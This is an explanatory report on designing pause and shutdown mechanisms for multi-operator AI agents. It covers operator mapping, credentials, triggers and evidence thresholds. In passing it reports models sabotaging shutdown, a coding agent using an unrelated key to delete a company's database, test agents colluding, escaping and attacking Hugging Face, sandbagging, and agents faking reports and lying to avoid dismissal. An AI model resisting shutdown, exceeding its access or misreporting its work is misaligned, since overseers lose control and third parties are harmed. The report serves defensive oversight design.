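# Designing pause and shutdown mechanisms for AI systems run by multiple operators

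## Systems with several operators, and what it means to stop one

A pause or shutdown mechanism for an AI system consists of the technical controls, agreements and procedures people use to halt the system, decide what to do next, and then restart it or end its operation. If one company runs a program on its own computers, ending a process may be enough. But in many commercial AI systems, one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third supplies the computers, and others supply the accounts and services through which the product acts. Each can halt its own part but not all the others, and a halt in one part can disable others that were working properly.

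### A purchasing agent and the firms behind it

A manufacturer might buy its packaging and spare parts through an AI agent. One software firm builds the agent and sells it by subscription. A second firm owns the language model inside the agent, runs it on request and charges by use. The builder keeps the agent's own software on servers rented from a third firm, a cloud host. A fourth firm handles payments through an account the manufacturer holds there. All four firms are operators, meaning organisations that run or control part of an AI system. The manufacturer is also an operator because it sets the budget.

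Products of this kind are on the market. In April 2026, the finance-software company Ramp added agents that sort employees' requests, find vendors and review contract terms, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026). A month earlier, Ramp and Visa had announced agents that pay corporate bills. Levelpath says its Ranger AI can run purchasing from the first request to payment, with people overseeing selected decisions (Lagonsin, *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*, 2026).

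Building on someone else's model is ordinary as well. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. (Some of the 30 come from the model makers themselves.)

An agent here means an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out actions in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, and further software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools. For example, the model's output might call for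 quotes on 2,000 cartons from three suppliers. The harness sends three emails, the replies come back as new input, and the model's next output picks a supplier. A chatbot would have drafted the emails and left a person to send them. For their index, Staufer and colleagues required an agent to manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and to have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as read them.

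### Where a halt takes hold

A language model cannot make a payment itself. It may output text such as "pay invoice 4417", but no payment happens until the builder's software, which holds the login for the payments account, sends the instruction. The legal scholar Perez bases much of his argument in *The Law of Stop* (2026) on this point. The software around the model is conventional and can be stopped in the usual ways. If someone revokes a credential (a password or digital key), closes an account or cuts a connection, the payment fails whatever the model outputs next.

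Telling the model to stop is a much weaker measure. Perez cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Resistance increased when the researchers moved the command to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above whatever the user types. Those tests were contrived, but the rate of resistance was still about 16% in a benchmark of benign, realistic scenarios, which is far too high for anyone to rely on an instruction. Models can also comply too readily. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when he told it to.

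But revoking a credential works only if somebody knows that the agent's software can reach it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts, four firms had a part in the system: PocketOS itself; Cursor, which made the agent; Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 model it ran on; and Railway, the cloud host that stored the data. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a deletion command. According to PocketOS's founder, Railway's setup carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Railway later said that it had restored the data.

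The distinction between model and software still holds in this case. If PocketOS had revoked that key beforehand, the command would have failed. But the agent's job did not involve that key, so a halt that covered only the credentials the agent was supposed to use would have left it active.

### Pause, review and shutdown

Suppose that on a Tuesday the purchasing agent is handling three things: an order for cartons that a supplier has already accepted, a quote for pump seals that expires on Thursday evening, and a payment that will go out overnight. At eleven o'clock the agent prepares an order for ten times the usual quantity of shrink film, from a supplier the manufacturer has never dealt with. The operators agreed months ago that any first order above $5,000 from a new supplier halts the agent until someone has looked at the order. This is a trigger, a condition the operators set in advance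 that starts a pause, a review or a shutdown when it is met.

A pause temporarily stops or limits the system's actions and keeps its state so that it can resume. The builder's software holds back the film order, the overnight payment and anything new, and saves the record of who has quoted what. It may still receive suppliers' emails, because a pause can cover only some actions. The cartons still arrive because the supplier already has that order.

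The review determines whether the agent resumes, resumes with limits or shuts down. For example, the reviewers may find that the film order was a misread decimal point and let the agent resume under a $1,000 ceiling. The review has a deadline because delay can rule out some options. If the reviewers finish on Friday, the quote for the seals will have lapsed before they can decide whether to accept it.

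Shutdown ends the system's operation, including its running tasks and its access to accounts and tools. The builder cancels the pending work, the payments firm withdraws the agent's access, and somebody at the manufacturer orders the seals by telephone. The agent can resume its work after a pause, but after a shutdown someone has to set it up again and decide again what it may access.

In both cases the operators want to leave the system in a safe state, the condition in which a halted system does least harm. This need not mean turning the power off. If the host cuts the server after the agent has placed an order but before its software has recorded it, the manufacturer's books show no order, and whoever takes over may well place it again. It would be safer to block new orders and let the recording finish. Chemical plants have a more violent version of this problem. Perez explains that an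 abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. He also points out that the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define one.

Stopping a system, even in an orderly way, does not undo what it has already sent out or changed elsewhere. Messages, orders, payments and changes to records stand until someone reverses them separately, which often requires the other party's consent.

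### The four questions

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of the problem, because stopping a system is something that institutions do. He breaks the problem into four questions, whose answers are much less obvious for the purchasing agent than for an escalator.

1. What can people technically interrupt? Perez calls this the question of technical affordances, and it includes how fast a stop works and what damage it does in passing. The model provider can cease answering the agent's requests, but instructions that the model has already issued may still go through. The payments firm can block payments, but not orders on credit.
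2. Who may interrupt it, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* puts the everyday version: when AI sits inside business software, does the decision belong to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer?
3. What evidence is enough? Perez's term is epistemic triggers. One strange order may be enough to hold that order back, and hardly enough to cut off every customer of the same builder.
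4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop? He calls this epistemic standing. The manufacturer's buyer knows whether the plant needs the film. The payments firm knows whether other customers have reported the supplier for fraud.

Anyone present can stop an escalator by pressing a button when they see danger, relying on common sense. The mechanism, the authority to use it, the reason for using it and the judgment involved fit together so well that people rarely notice they are separate.

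In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals to it and to a more restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. Anthropic had the technical means to stop the models, but not as selectively as the order required. The dispute was over whether the decision lay with the company or the government, what evidence justified it, and who had the final say on whether the model was safe. A purchasing agent that ran on Fable 5 would have lost its model when Anthropic withdrew it, even if the agent was working correctly, and its orders would still have been open and its payment login still valid.

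### Stopping too late and stopping without cause

Every stop mechanism can go unused in an emergency or be triggered needlessly, and escalators illustrate both risks. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once left its escalator buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and cause falls. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. A more conspicuous button brings more rescues but also more pranks, and any trigger involves the same trade-off. Lowering the purchasing agent's threshold from $5,000 to $500 would catch more bad orders, but it would also catch many good ones.

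The available record offers evidence about only one of the two errors, failing to stop a system in time. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of those, nobody stopped the system, and in 340 of the 972, a stop was available but went unused. Because the catalogue lists harms, it is a poor source of cases where a stop prevented harm, and it will hardly include any stops of systems that were doing nothing wrong. The figures are good evidence that late and missing stops are a real problem, but a designer can't use them to decide how to weigh those failures against false alarms.

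An AI system with several operators is more likely to be stopped late, partly because the party that notices a problem often can't end it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Incentives can also delay a stop, since a firm that charges by use loses money whenever the agent is idle.

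A stop can also fail to reach the agent. Reid and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation of several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access-management system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. Within one company this would be an embarrassing bug, but here a supplier has accepted the order and may already be shipping, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility, meaning that neither side can undo the commitment alone and that the agents act faster than the human or legal processes for remedying it.

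The clearest recent example of stopping without cause involved the hosting layer on which AI agents depend, not an agent itself. On 19 May 2026 an automated action at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, the host involved in the PocketOS deletion a month earlier. Railway had more than three million users and hosted around 10 million services, APIs and databases, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). In Railway's account of the outage, *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) call the suspension incorrect and say that it affected many other Google customers, with no individual warning beforehand. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage, so the judgement that there was no good cause is Railway's, though Google's quick restoration of the account is consistent with that judgement.

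Access came back within twenty minutes of Railway's first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, computing and networking each had to be recovered separately. Customers' services on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's cloud kept running but became unreachable, because the directory that routed traffic to them was hosted at Google. Then GitHub, the code-hosting service through which many customers log in, received a burst of retried requests from Railway and began to limit them, which blocked logins and new builds. That last step was a small cascade, in which one operator's halt causes another to halt. Financial regulators limit the same pattern in bank failures by imposing a temporary stay on the right to terminate contracts.

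An operator that sees only its own part of a system can't easily judge whether unusual activity is a problem. Forty orders to an unknown supplier in one afternoon look like fraud to the payments firm, which does not know that the manufacturer is opening a second plant. If the payments firm stops the agent, the plant may be left without cartons, and the firm does not have to explain the shortage.

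When any one operator can interrupt an agent but a full stop needs all of them, adding operators makes both needless interruptions and failed stops more likely. Suppose each of the four supplying firms wrongly halts its part in 1% of months, independently of the others. The manufacturer then suffers a needless interruption in $1-0.99^4$, or about 3.9%, of months. Now suppose the agent has gone wrong and each firm, again independently, has a 95% chance of acting in time. All four succeed with probability $0.95^4$, or about 81%. These percentages are invented, and in practice firms that share information would do better on both counts. Sometimes one firm's action is also enough. If the only danger is a fraudulent payment, the payments firm can deal with it alone.

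## Mapping the operators, their dependencies and their stop points

Whether one firm can stop an agent on its own depends on what the agent can reach and who controls each route. Operators can't work that out in the middle of an incident, so the first design step is to map every operator, what each one depends on, which credentials and subordinate agents exist, and who can halt what and how fast.

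### Drawing the map

The easiest way to map the operators is to start with what the agent can change in the outside world and work backwards. The purchasing agent can commit the manufacturer in two ways, by ordering goods and by paying for them. It sends orders by email, so its software must hold a login to a mail service. It makes payments through the account at the payments firm. The builder's software prepares both, using the model provider's model and the cloud host's servers. Anyone who started from the contracts for the agent would probably miss the mail service, which the manufacturer has used for years and did not buy for this purpose.

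An operator can also be a department. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, including a division or team. If finance controls the payments account and IT controls the mailboxes, each needs its own row on the map because neither can revoke the other's logins.

The next step is to map what each operator would lose if another one stopped. The contracts cover only the direct dependencies. The Google Cloud outage in May cut off even the services on Railway's own machines, because they depended on a directory at Google. Backups need the same check. Most widely used agents rely on the same three families of models, so a replacement agent from a different vendor may fail together with the one it replaces. Conversely, if the builder's software switches to a second company's model whenever the first is unavailable, cutting off the first model leaves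 the agent running on the second.

Credentials take longer to list because, as the PocketOS deletion showed, the list has to include those the agent could find as well as those it was given for the job. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC counts every credential available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the range of damage it could do. As Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, these include API keys, which identify a program to a service; SSH keys, which open remote computers; OAuth grants, which let one service act on a user's account at another; and sessions that are already logged in. Open sessions are easy to forget, and they may keep working after a password is changed.

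The NCSC also recommends a separate identity for each agent. If the purchasing agent logs in as the head of purchasing, the manufacturer can't lock it out without locking her out too. The NCSC also suggests a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and outside services and adds the credential to each request. The agent never holds the credential, and switching off the proxy cuts the agent off from every service it reaches that way.

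Some agents start others. The purchasing agent, for example, might launch three sub-agents to get quotes from three suppliers. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after someone terminates the agent that launched them. The map should therefore list which agents can start others, which credentials they pass on, and when each sub-agent expires. Reid and colleagues recommend sending the shutdown order down the chain, giving each sub-agent a fixed lifetime so that it ends even if the order never reaches it, and capping how many can run at once.

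The last step is to list the stop points, the places where someone can halt the system, such as a credential, a network link, a model service or a chip. For each one, the operators write down who can use it, how to reach that person at night, and how long the stop takes from the first alarm to the last action. Most of that time will probably be spent waiting for people to respond and decide. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That is quick for an organisation, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no stop that waits for a person could have prevented it. For actions that fast, the map should name a control that is already in place, such as withholding a permission or requiring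 confirmation.

The mapping sometimes reveals an action that nobody can halt or block. Under the NCSC's earlier guidance, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

### The purchasing agent's map

A finished map for the purchasing agent might look like this. The times are only illustrative.

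| Operator | Depends on | What it can halt | Time needed | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Builder, mail service, payments firm | The agent's mailbox login and payments key | 10 minutes by day, up to 12 hours at night | The agent's software; orders that suppliers have accepted |
| Agent builder | Model provider, cloud host | One task, one customer's agent or every customer's | 1 minute, day or night | Nothing new, but the logins stay valid |
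| Model provider | Its own data centres | The builder's access to the model, for all customers at once | 1 minute after it decides | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Cloud host | Power and network suppliers | The builder's servers | 5 minutes | Emails already sent; the logins stay valid |
| Payments firm | Banks | The agent's key or the manufacturer's whole account | 1 minute | Orders on credit |
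| Mail service | Its own data centres | The agent's login or the whole mailbox | 10 minutes | Payments |

None of the stop points in the table halts everything. But the manufacturer can prevent any new order or payment without the builder's help by revoking two logins, as long as the agent has no access to others. It can also revoke only the agent's permission to send email and leave its permission to read, so that the seal supplier's messages still arrive.

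The arrangement is weakest at night, when the overnight payment goes out and nobody who can revoke the payments key is at work. The builder is the only operator that can stop the agent quickly and also knows something about its tasks. The manufacturer could arrange with the builder for a night guard to request a halt by telephone, or it could move payments into office hours. Turner reports that the NCSC similarly suggests running agents first during the working day, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

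It also matters where the payment is waiting. Here it waits in the builder's software, which can hold it back. If the software had already sent it to the payments firm, dated for that night, stopping the agent would not cancel it. A commentator in Gulf News uses a similar example to warn that a quiet dashboard can make a problem look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

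Some stops last only if two operators act. Perez observes that, even at a single point in the system, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt. Suppose the manufacturer revokes the agent's key to the payments connection, but the builder administers that connection and can issue a new key. The revocation then lasts only until the builder's software requests a replacement, which it may do automatically. The map should record who can make each stop and who can undo it.

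### From chips to credentials

The stops in the table differ a good deal in how much else they disrupt. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts stops by level, from the hardware and buildings that run a model to the software and communications through which an agent acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the guide's term for the party that has technical control and can carry out the stop. This party need not be the company that developed or owns the technology. Every level allows both narrow and broad stops.

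At the hardware level, whoever runs the data centre can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Neither is a good way to stop the purchasing agent. Its requests go to whichever of the model provider's machines is free, so disconnecting one chip would interrupt a few other customers, and the agent's next request would go to another machine. Disconnecting the building would cut off many more customers. A hardware stop makes more sense when somebody runs their own copy of a model, because the provider can't stop that copy through its own service. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that the think tank believes they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

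A network stop can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. Its owner might be the cloud host, an internet provider or the manufacturer's own IT staff. If the builder runs all its customers' agents behind one address, blocking that address cuts off all of them. The agent's software keeps running behind the block, so investigators can still examine it.

The model provider controls access to the model and can refuse requests that carry a particular API key. In this example the key belongs to the builder, so refusing it cuts off every customer's agent unless the builder uses a separate key for each customer. The provider also can't easily judge whether the film order was a mistake, because it doesn't see the manufacturer's stock or accounts.

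The narrowest stops are in the harness and the credentials it uses. The builder controls the harness, while the credentials belong to the manufacturer and the outside services. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to MuleSoft, the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, though presumably only for credentials that the customer has registered with the product.

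Which level is right depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious user of a commercial model, whom the provider can block by address or by withdrawing access, with an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its deployer knowing. Halting the escaped agent may take several broad stops and much more coordination. They suggest four questions for anyone about to order a stop:

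1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. What is the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt it?
3. Who owns that intervention, and how can people contact them?
4. How will anyone verify that it worked?

A map made in advance lists the owners and their phone numbers, and it makes the least disruptive stop faster to find. It can't show where an incident is coming from if the source isn't on it.

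The NCSC advised in August that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, which may take more than ending the agent's process. It said they need a quick way to restrict the agent's network access and to interrupt traffic between the agent and the infrastructure running its model. If only the model is cut off, the purchasing agent's software can still carry out the last instruction unless its connections to the mail service and the payments firm are cut too.

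This works only if the links can be cut separately. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises keeping the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model apart where possible. The agency also recommends denying network access by default and permitting only listed connections. The purchasing agent might need three connections, to the model provider, the mail service and the payments firm, and the same list would identify the links to cut. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no outside access and puts the model on local machines, so it wouldn't work for an agent that emails suppliers. Hosting the model locally would also give the manufacturer more control, but the model provider could no longer help stop the agent. The NCSC's advice is provisional, since the agency is still preparing the formal guidance that will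 replace it.

### Missing means and missing authority

An operator may have the technical means to halt a system but lack the authority to do so, or the reverse, so a map needs to record both. Of the 972 incidents in Perez's study that nobody stopped, 632 were ones in which a stop was possible but something it needed was missing. Perez classed the gap as legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use, and as technical if someone would first have had to build the technology. Critics documented errors for years in COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending, but no institution existed to suspend it, so Perez classed the gap as legal. The gap was technical when a Tesla drove under a lorry in 2016, because the hazard detection that could have stopped the car did not yet exist.

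Authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632 cases, or four in five. The October 2026 version of the study divides the cases by type of harm and by how autonomous the system was, which shows that the overall figure is a poor guide to agents.

| Cases in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
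| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The purchasing agent fits two rows. The harm it could do is economic, and in that row the missing element was nearly always authority, but it is also an agentic system, where the missing element was usually technology. Of the 30 technical gaps in the agentic row, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Six cases are far too few to show what a firm with a purchasing agent is likely to lack, so it should check for both gaps.

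The larger numbers also have problems. Two language models from rival laboratories coded the incidents. Their codes matched less often on a system's autonomy and the type of harm than on what had stopped it, and the breakdown depends on the first two. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder, higher-stakes incidents on which the codes had matched and changed five. He has no measure of how consistently the coders distinguished legal gaps from technical ones, and he did not preregister the breakdown as a hypothesis.

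Perez's rule of coding deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps probably matters more than any of this. He reasoned that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either, and giving that more weight would move many cases into the technical category. The high legal shares for informational, economic and societal harm are therefore uncertain. The result for agentic systems depends less on this rule, but it is based on only 35 incidents.

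Only 32 of the 241 stops in the study used a built-in technical switch. The rest were 76 withdrawals by private organisations, 58 orders from government agencies, 41 court orders and 34 cut-offs by infrastructure providers. A map that lists only switches would leave out most of the ways harmful systems have been stopped, although few AI laws give anyone the power to order a stop.

### Who governs the other agents

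An operator's reach also depends on who runs the agents that its own agent interacts with. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can order any of them to stop, though others may operate some of the controls. An agent that runs on an outside vendor's model still belongs in this tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The purchasing agent therefore starts in this tier, even though its map has six operators. The manufacturer has authority over the system's only agent but needs other firms to carry out some of the stops, so the table is still needed once the tier is known.

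Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Suppose the film supplier has an agent that takes orders, and the two companies have a standing agreement. The manufacturer can halt its own agent but can no longer halt the whole exchange, and the supplier may prefer to keep selling. The manufacturer can influence the supplier's agent only through terms the two companies agreed beforehand, such as shared identities, common message formats, monitoring and a way to resolve disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework for both.

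Open environments have no central authority. The purchasing agent might find a new supplier online and negotiate with an agent whose owner nobody can identify. The manufacturer can refuse to deal with that agent, contain the exchange and check what it receives, but it can't ask anyone to stop the agent. Anything further depends on voluntary standards and on public infrastructure that the manufacturer doesn't control.

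A deployment can leave the first tier without any decision by the organisation that runs it. Reid and colleagues caution that if a supplier starts using an agent where the designers expected a person to reply, an independently governed agent has joined the system. The manufacturer might not notice, since the replies would look much the same. This is not far off. Pactum's software already negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, although people still reply for the suppliers. The map should therefore record which suppliers use agents, and somebody should ask them again periodically.

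### An intrusion from an unknown source

Nobody had mapped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and broke out to the open internet. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their automated scorer worked.

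Hugging Face could stop the intrusion only on its own systems. In CSET's terms, it could not tell where the incident was coming from, so it could not identify the intervention owner to contact. The owner was OpenAI, which took four days to recognise the agents as its own. A map based on the test's design would not have helped much, because it would have left out the routes between the agents and out to the internet, which were the two that mattered. The first public account, on 21 July, described a single system rather than several agents, and the reports that corrected it came out on 26 August.

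Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports NCSC advice that is directly relevant to those four days. Organisations whose agents communicate with other people's systems should make it as easy as possible for others to identify where the activity comes from. Turner reports that emerging methods include internet addresses that outsiders can look up and identifying details in outgoing messages. The address is probably the better safeguard against an escaped agent, which may stop signing its messages, but it helps only if the traffic leaves through the operator's own connection.

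OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Any of them might have been the first to notice something wrong, and many may have had no contact at OpenAI. An operator's map should include a way for outsiders to report its agents and a person who can match each report to the agents running at the time.

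Hugging Face also found that it depended on AI tools to help analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. According to Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment and attacked a third party* (2026), a law firm's note on the incident, the company eventually switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, on its own infrastructure. The map should also include the tools and channels that people need during a stop. The manufacturer, for example, may only need to keep the builder's emergency number somewhere other than the mailbox it will lock during the stop.

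## Choosing the evidence that sets off a pause

Once the operators know who can stop what, they have to agree on when to stop it. The purchasing agent's only trigger so far is the $5,000 limit on first orders from new suppliers. That limit would not catch an agent that leaks one supplier's prices to another, or a defect in the model that affects all the builder's customers at once. The operators need several triggers and a rule for what to do when only one of them fires.

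### Four kinds of trigger

A measured threshold pauses the system when a measurement crosses a set limit. Software can apply it instantly at any hour, and nobody has to argue about it. But it misses whatever isn't measured, and anyone who knows the limit can stay under it. For example, a $4,500 first order followed by a $40,000 second one would pass the manufacturer's check.

AI developers apply thresholds to whole models. Their safety frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer adds specified safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) complain in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the companies have largely written these thresholds themselves. The wording can also make a threshold hard to cross. *Evaluating AI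 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Meta's commitment to stop development covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model no more dangerous than those already available might never qualify. Perez cites research on sandbagging, in which a model distorts the results by deliberately failing a test of its abilities. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

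Operators can also list events that always cause a pause, such as the agent using a credential that nobody gave it. A list covers things that no single number captures, but it misses events that nobody thought of. The firm with the most to lose is also often the one that decides whether a listed event has happened, a problem Perez calls the self-judging trigger. California and New York, for instance, require developers to report when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count, and a developer could argue at length about what a test was designed to elicit. The agent can interfere with the evidence too. In one experiment Perez describes, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied doing so. The records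 that show whether an event happened should therefore be kept where the agent can't write to them.

People can report problems that nobody listed in advance. A plant's buyer knows that it doesn't need ten times the usual shrink film, and banks, hospitals and airlines often run into an AI failure before the model's provider does. But people stop paying attention to a process that rarely needs them. Perez describes experiments in which models sabotaged the human oversight meant to catch them, and he attributes their success as much to lax, overtrusting evaluators as to the models' skill. An operator can also discourage reports by sending them to a sales contact, who has an incentive to reassure the customer. Some reports may be false, since a supplier that lost a contract might complain about the agent just to have it paused.

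A court or regulator can order a system stopped even if its operators don't want to stop it. Few AI laws provide for such an order based on risk rather than on a firm's own judgement. Perez found two such triggers among forty laws, policies and other AI governance instruments. Korea's applies to imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam's is a transitional power that lets the state authority have an existing system suspended if it finds a risk of serious harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would allow orders after a defined incident. The main weakness of outside orders is that the authority usually gets its information from the firm it would be stopping. If the firm is slow to hand over its records, or its AI system has altered them, the order will come late or not at all.

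### How much evidence a pause needs

A pause should need less evidence than a shutdown because a mistaken pause costs less. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has gone wrong, $L$ the loss if it has and nobody stops it, and $C$ the cost of stopping it when nothing is wrong. Stopping is worthwhile when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose a bad film order would cost the manufacturer $20,000. If holding the agent unnecessarily for two hours costs $200 in staff time, a pause is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds about 1%. If an unnecessary shutdown costs $10,000, because someone has to rebuild the agent's access and repeat its work, the probability has to exceed about 33%. A 5% probability of a fault therefore justifies a pause but not a shutdown. The pause also gives reviewers time to find out whether a fault is likely.

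Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responders must pause an activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, the small unit of text a model works in, and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30 minutes begin. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging the activity, so an hour could pass before anything stops. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

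OpenAI applied a similarly low standard to Astra, a model it was developing in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which limited the disruption if the pause proved unnecessary.

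The harm a pause does depends on how much it stops and for how long. Holding one film order does little harm, but pausing every customer of the same builder does a lot. Even the manufacturer's own pause becomes harmful on Thursday evening, when the quote for the pump seals expires. The more harm a pause would do, the stronger the evidence required to set it off should be.

### Pooling the alarms of twenty operators

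A low standard of evidence produces many false alarms, and the number grows with every operator that can raise one. Suppose that twenty operators share a platform for purchasing agents, and that each independently raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks. If any one alarm pauses the platform, the chance of a wrongful pause in a given week is

$$1-0.99^{20} \approx 0.182,$$

or 18.2%, which comes to nine or ten weeks a year. If the rule requires two alarms in the same week, the weeks with exactly one alarm no longer count. Their probability is $20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.165$. Subtracting this leaves 0.017, so the platform pauses wrongly in 1.7% of weeks, or less than once a year.

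Now suppose there is a real fault, but it touches only three of the twenty operators, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it that week. One alarm is enough with probability

$$1-0.7^3 = 0.657,$$

whereas at least two of the three notice with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216.$$

Requiring a second alarm removes nine-tenths of the wrongful pauses, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real fault from 65.7% to 21.6%. The trade is so bad because all twenty operators can raise a false alarm and only three can see the fault. (An unrelated false alarm will sometimes supply the missing second vote, which raises the 21.6% to about 29%, but a designer shouldn't rely on that.)

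It would be better to ask for a second opinion than to wait for one. The first alarm could hold back only the suspect action and prompt two other operators who see the same part of the system to check it. If each of them would recognise a real fault 80% of the time and wrongly confirm a false alarm 5% of the time, the platform would pause for 63.9% of real faults, nearly as many as under the one-alarm rule, and would pause wrongly in only 3.3% of weeks. These percentages are invented too, but they show why the map needs to record which operators can see the same activity. An alarm that fires only because another operator has stopped should not count as a second opinion.

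### Operators that share a model

These calculations are valid only if the operators make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they all use the same model to watch their agents. An update to that model could set off twenty false alarms in one week, and a fault the model can't detect could go unnoticed by all three operators.

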